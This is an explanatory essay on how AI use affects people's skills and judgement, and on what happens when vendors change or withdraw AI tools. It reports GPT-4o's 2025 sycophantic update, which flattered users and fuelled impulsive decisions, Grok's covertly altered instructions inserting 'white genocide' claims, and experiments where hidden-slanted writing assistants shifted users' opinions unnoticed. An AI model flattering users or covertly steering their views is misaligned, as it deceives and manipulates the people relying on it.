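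Adults who already know how to work with fractions can also do worse after using AI, at least for a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants had 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% in the control group, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

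Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they therefore screened people before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%, and the AI group again skipped more.

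These findings are causal, and a more accurate model would not have changed them much, because the assistant already had the right answers. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Participants were also paid the same regardless of how well they did, so some of the skipping may have come from irritation at losing a convenience. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last until the next day, but they cite another randomised trial, by Barcaui, which found lasting deficits in undergraduates after coursework with AI.

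For professionals who use AI over months, the main evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started to use AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the centres adopted it with 648 done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

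This was an observational study, and Margondai and colleagues list several good objections to it. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do much of their looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse. A randomised trial had earlier found that this class of AI didn't improve detection. An editorial on another colonoscopy study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The six-point fall is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill.

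In aviation, where the record is longer, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These abilities are much closer than steering is to what people now hand to AI systems.

### Misjudging one's own thinking

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which gave either the right answer or the tempting one at random. In the first of three experiments, these participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

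Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately offloading a limited task, such as a sum. Surrender looks a lot like automatic belief, which is one of the trust-and-glue conditions.

People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so they did slightly better overall, at about 51%. On these figures, the assistant would have raised accuracy even if it had been right only a little more than a third of the time, so surrender to a reliable system could easily make a person more accurate.

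More worryingly, confidence was nearly 12 points higher among people who had the assistant, and it did not fall significantly in those who got more wrong answers from the assistant. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. People still did worse when the assistant was wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which appeared even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from surveys. In one by Lee and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues cite, 319 knowledge workers described 936 uses of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but a survey can't show which led to which.

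People can also be wrong about how much they rely on AI. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had 342 students answer reasoning questions. Two thirds of them could then consult ChatGPT before giving a final answer, and Ren gave half of this group a short reflection prompt before they answered. Those who got the prompt accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for those who didn't. The prompted students also judged their own reliance more accurately, and were less inclined to take credit for successes while blaming the AI or the task for failures. Ren assigned the prompt at random, so it caused these improvements, though the study tested only short academic tasks.

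None of these experiments asked people what they could do unaided and then tested them. Some evidence suggests that users have some sense of how AI affects their abilities. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI reported learning less than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. *Is It Mine or Not Mine?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 trainee teachers in China. Those who relied on AI out of habit worried more that their lesson designs were not really theirs and that their own ability was declining. Su and colleagues note that they measured the worry, not the ability. People may misjudge AI's contribution more while they have a fluent answer in front of them than when someone later asks them what they learned.

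### Calculators, computers and ageing

Benge and Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that handing work to machines generally weakens the mind, since the harm should have appeared by now among people who have used computers for decades. Margondai and colleagues describe the finding as support for a "technological reserve" over a "digital dementia". They add that two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

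The evidence about ageing is correlational. People whose minds are starting to fail may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern even if using computers had no benefit. Most of these older adults learned to write and calculate long before they had such tools, so the result is weak evidence about anyone like Marta's trainee. Cognitive impairment is also much broader than losing practice at one skill, so a person could forget how to add fractions without being impaired.

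Calculators are a harder case for pessimists, because the students were still learning. But a calculator's user still has to decide which sum to do, whereas an AI system can take over the reasoning too. Margondai and colleagues think this might make generative AI different from earlier tools, but they treat it as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The Turkish trial fits their hypothesis. The success of GPT Tutor also fits if its safeguards left more of the thinking to the students.

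So the older evidence is a good argument against the idea that all offloading is harmful, but a much weaker one against the narrower claim that people don't learn what they have AI do for them.

### How dependence grows

A person can come to depend on a tool without losing any ability. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let non-technical consultants do data science tasks. The AI worked like an "exoskeleton", and the consultants lost the extra ability when they lost the AI. They were no worse than before, but a consultant who had meanwhile accepted a job that required data science would struggle to do it without the AI. Similarly, Marta may plan menus as well as ever and still depend on ChatGPT because she now takes on twice as many events.

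This kind of dependence grows as people take on more. Researchers worry more about a second kind, which could reinforce itself. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of students, raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it alone, and then need to delegate more. The survey also found that older students and those with more experience of AI were not necessarily more thoughtful users, so time alone may not solve the problem.

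Liu and colleagues suggest two ways such a cycle could work. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, and doing the tasks unaided then feels harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem also never find out what they can do, so they may give up on things they could have done.

Nobody has yet followed people through the whole cycle. There is causal evidence that delegating to AI makes people do worse alone, but the idea that doing worse alone leads them to delegate more is mostly conjecture. Shen and Tamkin's paper suggests how strong the temptation to use AI can be. In an early trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings.

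### Dependent and autonomous offloading

Zhu and colleagues argue that how people offload thinking to AI matters more than how much they offload. In dependent offloading, people let AI do the core thinking and accept the result with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, they use its output as a starting point, compare it with their own reasoning and decide for themselves. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 students and young professionals in three waves, two weeks apart. Dependent offloaders later rated themselves lower on working without AI and on independent judgement, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.30. The correlations for autonomous offloaders were positive, at 0.20 and 0.14.

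The two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so knowing that Marta offloads autonomously barely helps predict whether she also offloads dependently. Both habits were equally associated with feeling that AI saved time and effort, so users can't tell from this immediate benefit which habit they are practising.

These are modest correlations between self-reports. People who already doubt their ability may delegate more for that reason. Zhu and colleagues measured each variable only once, so they can't show that anyone changed.

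People can also use AI skilfully without using it autonomously. In *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, Si, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 353 Chinese university students and found that those who offloaded more deeply also reported giving up more of their cognitive autonomy. About a quarter of the students combined deep use with high dependence. These findings are also self-reported, but they are consistent with a familiar type of expert user, who is very good at getting results from an AI system and no longer starts a task without it.

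Whether people plan their work before using AI may matter more than their expertise. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (Li, Xian and Du, 2026) reports interviews with 50 students at five Chinese universities. Students felt the work was theirs if they had planned it before turning to AI, then evaluated and revised the output, and could explain their final decisions. When AI had supplied the structure and the argument, they described shallow memories of the work and had trouble explaining it. Interviews can't show that planning first protects anyone's ability, but they give researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

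Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows why testing is necessary. Of the people with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Hints may not be why they did better than the people who got answers. The 12% who hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, who hadn't used it either. The people who chose not to use the AI must have differed from the average participant in some way that three easy pretest problems didn't reveal, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

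The best causal evidence that people can use AI in better ways therefore comes from GPT Tutor and Ren's reflection prompt, and in both cases the researchers changed the conditions of use instead of leaving it to the students to use AI well. Liu and colleagues doubt that relying on users will ever be enough. They call measures such as shorter sessions "band-aids" because anyone who gets tired can always get a complete answer. Marta can resolve to sketch each menu herself before she opens ChatGPT, and that would probably help. On a busy Friday, though, a lot will depend on whether ChatGPT answers her first message with a question or a finished menu, and OpenAI sets that default.

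## What happens when the company changes how the tool answers?

A company can change the answers its users get without taking anything away from them. Marta's ChatGPT could look the same as it did the day before, with the sesame note still in its memory, and yet plan different menus. OpenAI could cause this by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or changing the rules for its memory. It could also sell advertising space next to the answers or, in principle, inside them.

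Standing instructions allow the most precise control, because one added sentence can immediately change the answers on a single subject. Retraining is less precise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores the responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects the model's behaviour everywhere, including in conversations nobody had in mind when choosing the weights.

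### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the next year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name. An update in late April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

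The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the model more agreeable. In some cases the stored memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

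None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users and released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had used a new model, the same model with different instructions, and then the old model again, all under one name. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because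 it expected the changes to be subtle, but it has since promised to tell users about subtle updates too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result, and the company reversed it quickly. But users' approval was part of the cause. Someone who gets a flattering answer may sincerely rate it as good, and training on such ratings tends to produce more flattery. OpenAI's account includes no measure of how the update affected anyone's beliefs or decisions, so it is hard to say how much harm those few days caused.

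### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which are largely without evidence. In one example from VentureBeat, a user had asked why business software is hard to replace.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that the replies stopped within a few hours, that someone deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters'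 questions for more than a day.

People noticed this change mainly because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, most users would have had no reason to suspect it. An answer with a political slant looks much like any other answer, and people who ask about a subject often know little about it.

xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and it started to publish Grok's standing instructions. This was more than some larger competitors did. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed these instructions for their leading systems. But publication only helps if it is complete. The same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a line in the instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically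 correct. Willison found that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published versions, and he urged xAI to publish each new version automatically.

### Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Logged-in adults see them on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company labels every advertisement, separates it visually from the answer, and doesn't show advertisers anyone's chats. The company also doesn't place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It chooses which advertisements to show based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements. If Marta had a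 free account, a conversation about recipes could bring up an advertisement for a grocery delivery service.

The business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and operating in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The advertising company WPP Media forecasts that advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google (Axios, 2026). Google has tested ads in its search engine's AI Mode. In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google was hiring an engineering director to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot as well.

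OpenAI has also changed how the advertisements work. In February it said that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how, by October, a language model was interpreting what the user wanted over several turns of conversation and the system was auctioning the space. That month OpenAI also confirmed that it was testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

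OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence the answers, and that this "will always remain true". Newspapers have long printed labelled advertisements beside independent articles, so it would be odd to treat a labelled advertisement beside an independent answer as a new kind of threat. But users have to trust that the answer is independent. Although Marta can see which company paid for the advertisement, she can't tell why the answer above it mentions one fish supplier and not another.

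The separation may also become harder to maintain. Since September, OpenAI has been testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. OpenAI's advertising policies prohibit advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice so closely that users could mistake them for part of the product. This rule will be harder to apply to a second chatbot that users reach from inside ChatGPT than to a picture of an enchilada kit.

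### Experiments on opinion change

The best evidence on whether slanted output changes what people think comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the old model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the suggestions favored the view that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. The researchers produced the slant by inserting a hidden instruction into the text before sending it to the model, which is essentially how a vendor's standing instructions work.

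Participants whose assistant was slanted toward one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and accepted only 11.5% in full, so they hadn't simply let it write for them. People who rushed were more affected, but the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

Their opinions also moved, though less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The standardised effect size (the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the whole task took about six minutes.

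Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to find out what was possible. They also asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced them. Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, addressed this second weakness in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments, which involved 2,582 people in total, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

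In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group, on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than getting them as suggestions. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggestions. They aren't a random sample, because they chose to reject the suggestions. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so one would expect this group to lean away from its view, if anything.

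In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and the control group didn't move. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They expected the warning to help because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, but neither measure reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people also remained susceptible when they saw a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which says it can make mistakes.

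Half a point is half the distance between "not sure" and the next answer on the scale, so few people will have changed sides. The researchers don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. Mor Naaman, one of the team, is more concerned about the total effect of one slanted model on a large population. He told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the result of an American election.

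These participants were trying to express their own views, and the slant came through the help they got in doing so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is about persuasion in conversation, which is a more direct form of influence. The writing experiments are probably closer to the situation of someone who drafts emails and reports with an AI system all day.

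### Planting a belief and erasing one

Newspapers also shift opinions by choosing what to print, and people don't usually call this manipulation. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often define manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. The entry also raises the question of whether all such influence is manipulation. If it is, playing cheerful music in a shop would count as manipulation.

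In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (2020), the philosopher J. Adam Carter gives a narrower test, designed for minds that extend into devices. He says that either of two kinds of manipulation is enough to violate a person's freedom of thought, though he doesn't claim that these are the only ways to violate it. In "acquisition manipulation", someone causes a person to have a belief or desire that isn't autonomous. Carter counts a belief as non-autonomous if it bypassed the person's own faculties when it was formed and the person can't easily give it up. In "eradication manipulation", someone removes an autonomous belief, or stops it from having its effect, in a way that bypasses the person's faculties.

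He illustrates the test with an Otto who has replaced his notebook with a brain implant that stores his calendar online:

- An update adds public holidays to Otto's calendar without his knowledge. Carter calls this acquisition manipulation, although the dates are correct and useful.
- An update keeps adding suggestions from Otto's other devices, such as late opening hours and new documentaries. Otto agreed to it, but he had almost no time to decide and no proper explanation. He can no longer tell his own plans from the software's, and Carter again finds acquisition manipulation.
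- An update deletes whatever an algorithm considers clutter, by rules that the company hasn't made clear. This is eradication manipulation.
- A newer device connects Otto's stored facts and suggests conclusions. He understands how it works, but it interferes with the slow, unconscious stage of problem-solving, so he misses insights he would otherwise have had. Carter counts this as eradication manipulation too, because it blocks thoughts.

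Carter contrasts these with personalised hologram advertisements from a science fiction series. He says the holograms, however aggressive, only nudge people, who remain free to ignore them. By this standard, ordinary labelled advertisements in ChatGPT influence people without manipulating them.

ChatGPT's self-revising memory is much closer to Otto's implant. If a new rule led the software to drop the sesame note as out of date, Marta would lose something she had deliberately stored, and she might find out only when Mr Linden fell ill. If the note was one of her beliefs, that would match Carter's third case almost exactly. If it was only a record she consulted, OpenAI would have lost her record, which could be just as dangerous for Mr Linden but wouldn't erase anything in her mind.

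Added notes are a less clear case. Carter's verdict on the public holidays seems too harsh even by his own test. He explains how the dates bypassed Otto's faculties but not why Otto would be unable to give them up, and Otto could presumably delete them once he noticed. People also often want vendors to make changes in the background. In an example from Clowes and colleagues, the maker of a basketball statistics app quietly fixes a bug and thereby corrects its users' beliefs. Vendors may still need consent for such changes, but secrecy alone doesn't seem to make a change manipulative.

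A user can read a slanted answer and reject it, and the answer doesn't alter anything they have stored. The Grok incident therefore looks more like a newspaper owner ordering a paragraph about South Africa to be added to every article. It was an abuse of readers' trust, but their faculties were working well enough for many of them to find it absurd.

The writing assistants come closer to planting a belief. Their users read the suggestions, so nothing bypassed their faculties completely. But if the arguments had persuaded people by their merits, reading them as a list should have worked about as well, and it didn't. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people about the slant afterwards made no difference to their new opinions, at least in the short term. These results are the best evidence so far that an AI system can partly meet both of Carter's conditions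 without an implant. They don't show that people can't shed the opinion, because nobody checked on the participants later.

Flattery is different again, since it doesn't favour any particular belief. When users read in GPT-4o's answers that their doubts were justified or their plans brilliant, this strengthened whatever they already thought. Comparing this with Carter's fourth case is a bit strained. A person who hears only agreement may never have the second thoughts that would have stopped them, but a flattering friend has the same effect, and most people would call the friend a bad influence without accusing them of erasing anything.

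Slanting an AI system's answers can come closer to manipulation than slanting a newspaper, even if the owner's motives are the same. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same edition, so rivals and critics can point out its slant, but an AI system writes each answer for one person, and often nobody else sees it. Newspaper readers also know that they are reading someone else's words, whereas a person who writes with an assistant presents the result as their own.

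### Can users notice a change and correct for it?

Vendors could reply that users can learn an AI system's biases and allow for them, as people have always done with newspapers and other biased sources. They could add that if the answers get worse, users will complain, as they did about GPT-4o and Grok, and the company will have to fix the problem.

Both of those changes were fairly crude, and people are much worse at noticing subtler ones. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants noticed that the assistant was unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30% when it didn't. In the follow-up, about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". People are therefore least likely to notice a slant that suits them, as when OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model. Even when people notice a fault, they can't always identify it, as Claude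 Code users found in spring 2026.

The participants who were warned about the bias still moved as far as the others. The vendors' reply assumes that people can correct for a bias they know about, but for this kind of influence they apparently can't, at least not after a single warning. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might work better next to each slanted suggestion, but the team hasn't tested this.

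A better version of the reply needs only a few people to watch closely and warn everyone else, as Willison does for standing instructions and as reporters did with Grok. Researchers can also put the same questions to a system every week and compare the answers. This scrutiny probably deters vendors from making large, deliberate changes. It is less effective against changes that depend on a user's memory or past chats, because an outsider who asks the same question from a fresh account will get a different answer. The watchers also can only report a problem. Marta couldn't have restored the old GPT-4o herself, however early she had noticed the flattery.

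Individual users can also protect themselves to some extent. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the seed of an idea is his. A 2024 experiment gives a rough idea of how much this habit might help. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces were mostly happy or mostly sad before they saw a biased AI system's answer. When the two answers differed, participants kept their own about two thirds of the time and switched to the system's answer the rest of the time.

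## What happens when the company withdraws the tool?

A company may remove one function from a tool, retire a model, or close a service to a whole country. If Marta lost ChatGPT on a Friday morning, she would plan the weekend's menus more slowly and might forget about the sesame. She would have lost some ability and would be annoyed, but she probably wouldn't grieve. Some users do grieve, because they had become attached to what the company removed. Researchers know much more about these users' reactions than about what users could no longer do.

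The best-documented withdrawals of hosted AI systems differ widely in their causes and in how much warning users got. Replika is an AI companion app. Doubao and Qwen are general chatbots from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba, in which users could build their own characters.

| What the company withdrew | Cause | Notice | How long it was gone | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role play in Replika, February 2023 | Order from Italy's data protection authority | None | Seven weeks, for existing users | Users' posts, surveys and experiments |
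| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Order from the same authority | None | Four weeks | Programmers' output |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | None | A few days, for paying users | Users' posts |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Low use | 15 days | Permanently | Users' posts |
| Custom characters in Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | New Chinese rules | 12 days (Doubao), 6 days (Qwen) | Permanently, as far as users know | Interviews in the press |

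### Programmers in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after making changes.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, since programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT overnight while similar programmers elsewhere in Europe kept it. In their first paper, from 2023, they followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose in Italy, so some of the programmers may have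 recovered by getting ChatGPT back.

A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found instead that the effect depended on experience. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones produced more code for a short time, and better code. Perhaps they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023, though the output figures alone can't show this.

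The one natural experiment on ability doesn't support the claim that people's work collapses when they lose the tool. It is also a poor guide to the effects of a withdrawal now, because ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and hardly anyone could have built a job around it or let a skill decay by relying on it. A programmer who has spent two years handing whole tasks to an AI agent would presumably lose far more.

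### Replika and the loss of a companion

About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind the app, removed erotic role play, which subscribers had been paying for. Companions that had returned a user's advances now answered "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users didn't know why it had happened or whether it would last. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

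De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts with words related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly described a struggle with mental health, and in 32 of those the user blamed the change in Replika. Mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Many of the people posting were angry customers, who may also have been grieving.

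The same paper measured the two reactions separately. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever, and to rate their disappointment and their mourning on 100-point scales. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing their Replika. But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than anything else on the list except a pet (75). A favourite brand scored 47. These were devoted users, whom the researchers recruited through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive, and they were only predicting how they would feel.

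Luka gave in after seven weeks and let people who had joined before February go back to their old companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, some of whom imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested. The option to undo the update lowered their average mourning from 51 points to 39, still far above the 8 points among people whose companion hadn't changed. In this second group, the option raised mourning to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

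In another experiment, an update that only improved the companion's command of language also led people to expect slightly more mourning than no update did. The updates in these experiments were imaginary, so the results establish only what causes people to expect grief. The Reddit posts are about a real loss, but they come from people who chose to post. Together, the experiments and posts are fairly good evidence that the company's decision hurt some users badly, but they don't show how many.

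### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI didn't sell it as a companion, and people used it for all kinds of tasks. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, most users lost access immediately. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o persuaded OpenAI to bring it back for paying users within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described attachment to it. Nearly half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment. One user, who had named the character they talked to Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the model a "partner in my creative business" and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

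Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights and consent (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. This suggests that some people objected to how OpenAI had acted and not only to what they had lost. However, the finding is a correlation between kinds of wording, in posts from just 381 accounts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments in Japanese and English, shows the same mixture of reactions, quoting one person who "cried all morning" and another who complained that the new model struggled with reasoning.

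On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep it inside their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. This time the protest was larger and lasted longer. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, the most common reasons were:

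- trust or a continuing relationship (37%)
- the way GPT-4o wrote and responded (31%)
- users' rights (29%)
- the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%)

Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. A post could count under two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, more asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility than asked for the model back. Hardly any asked for compensation.

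These percentages are provisional. Wu had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts, and has so far checked only its sorting of the reasons against a human reader's, on a sample of 200. The hashtag also attracted committed people, who averaged about ten posts each.

Neither Lai nor Wu measured what users could do before and after they lost the model. When a user says that GPT-5 is no substitute, they may mean that it writes worse scripts or that it isn't Rui. Many may have meant both. A novelist who has learned how to get good dialogue out of one model loses that skill when the model is withdrawn, even if its successor scores higher on every test.

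### Custom characters in China

In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes them article by article. The rules bar companies from catering to users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships, and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. Work assistants and educational services are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

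In early July, days before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove custom characters from Doubao and Qwen for everyone. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant in June. The Next Web (2026) reports that people had used the feature to build tutors and assistants as well as companions, so some of them lost tools that the rules exempt.

Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, while Qwen began switching characters off on 10 July and warned users that they would lose their settings and conversations. Both companies said users could save these through screenshots or exports, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*.

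Users who save their chats can still lose the character. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who had built a Doubao character from her ex-boyfriend's personality and recordings of his voice. She and the character had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. After the shutdown, she moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same.

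Chen's story also shows why a government might want to intervene, since her chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. By contrast, a postgraduate named Li, who once chatted with her character for more than five hours a day, said it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood the legal and business reasons for the shutdown but felt that its bluntness disregarded users' rights and their emotional investment.

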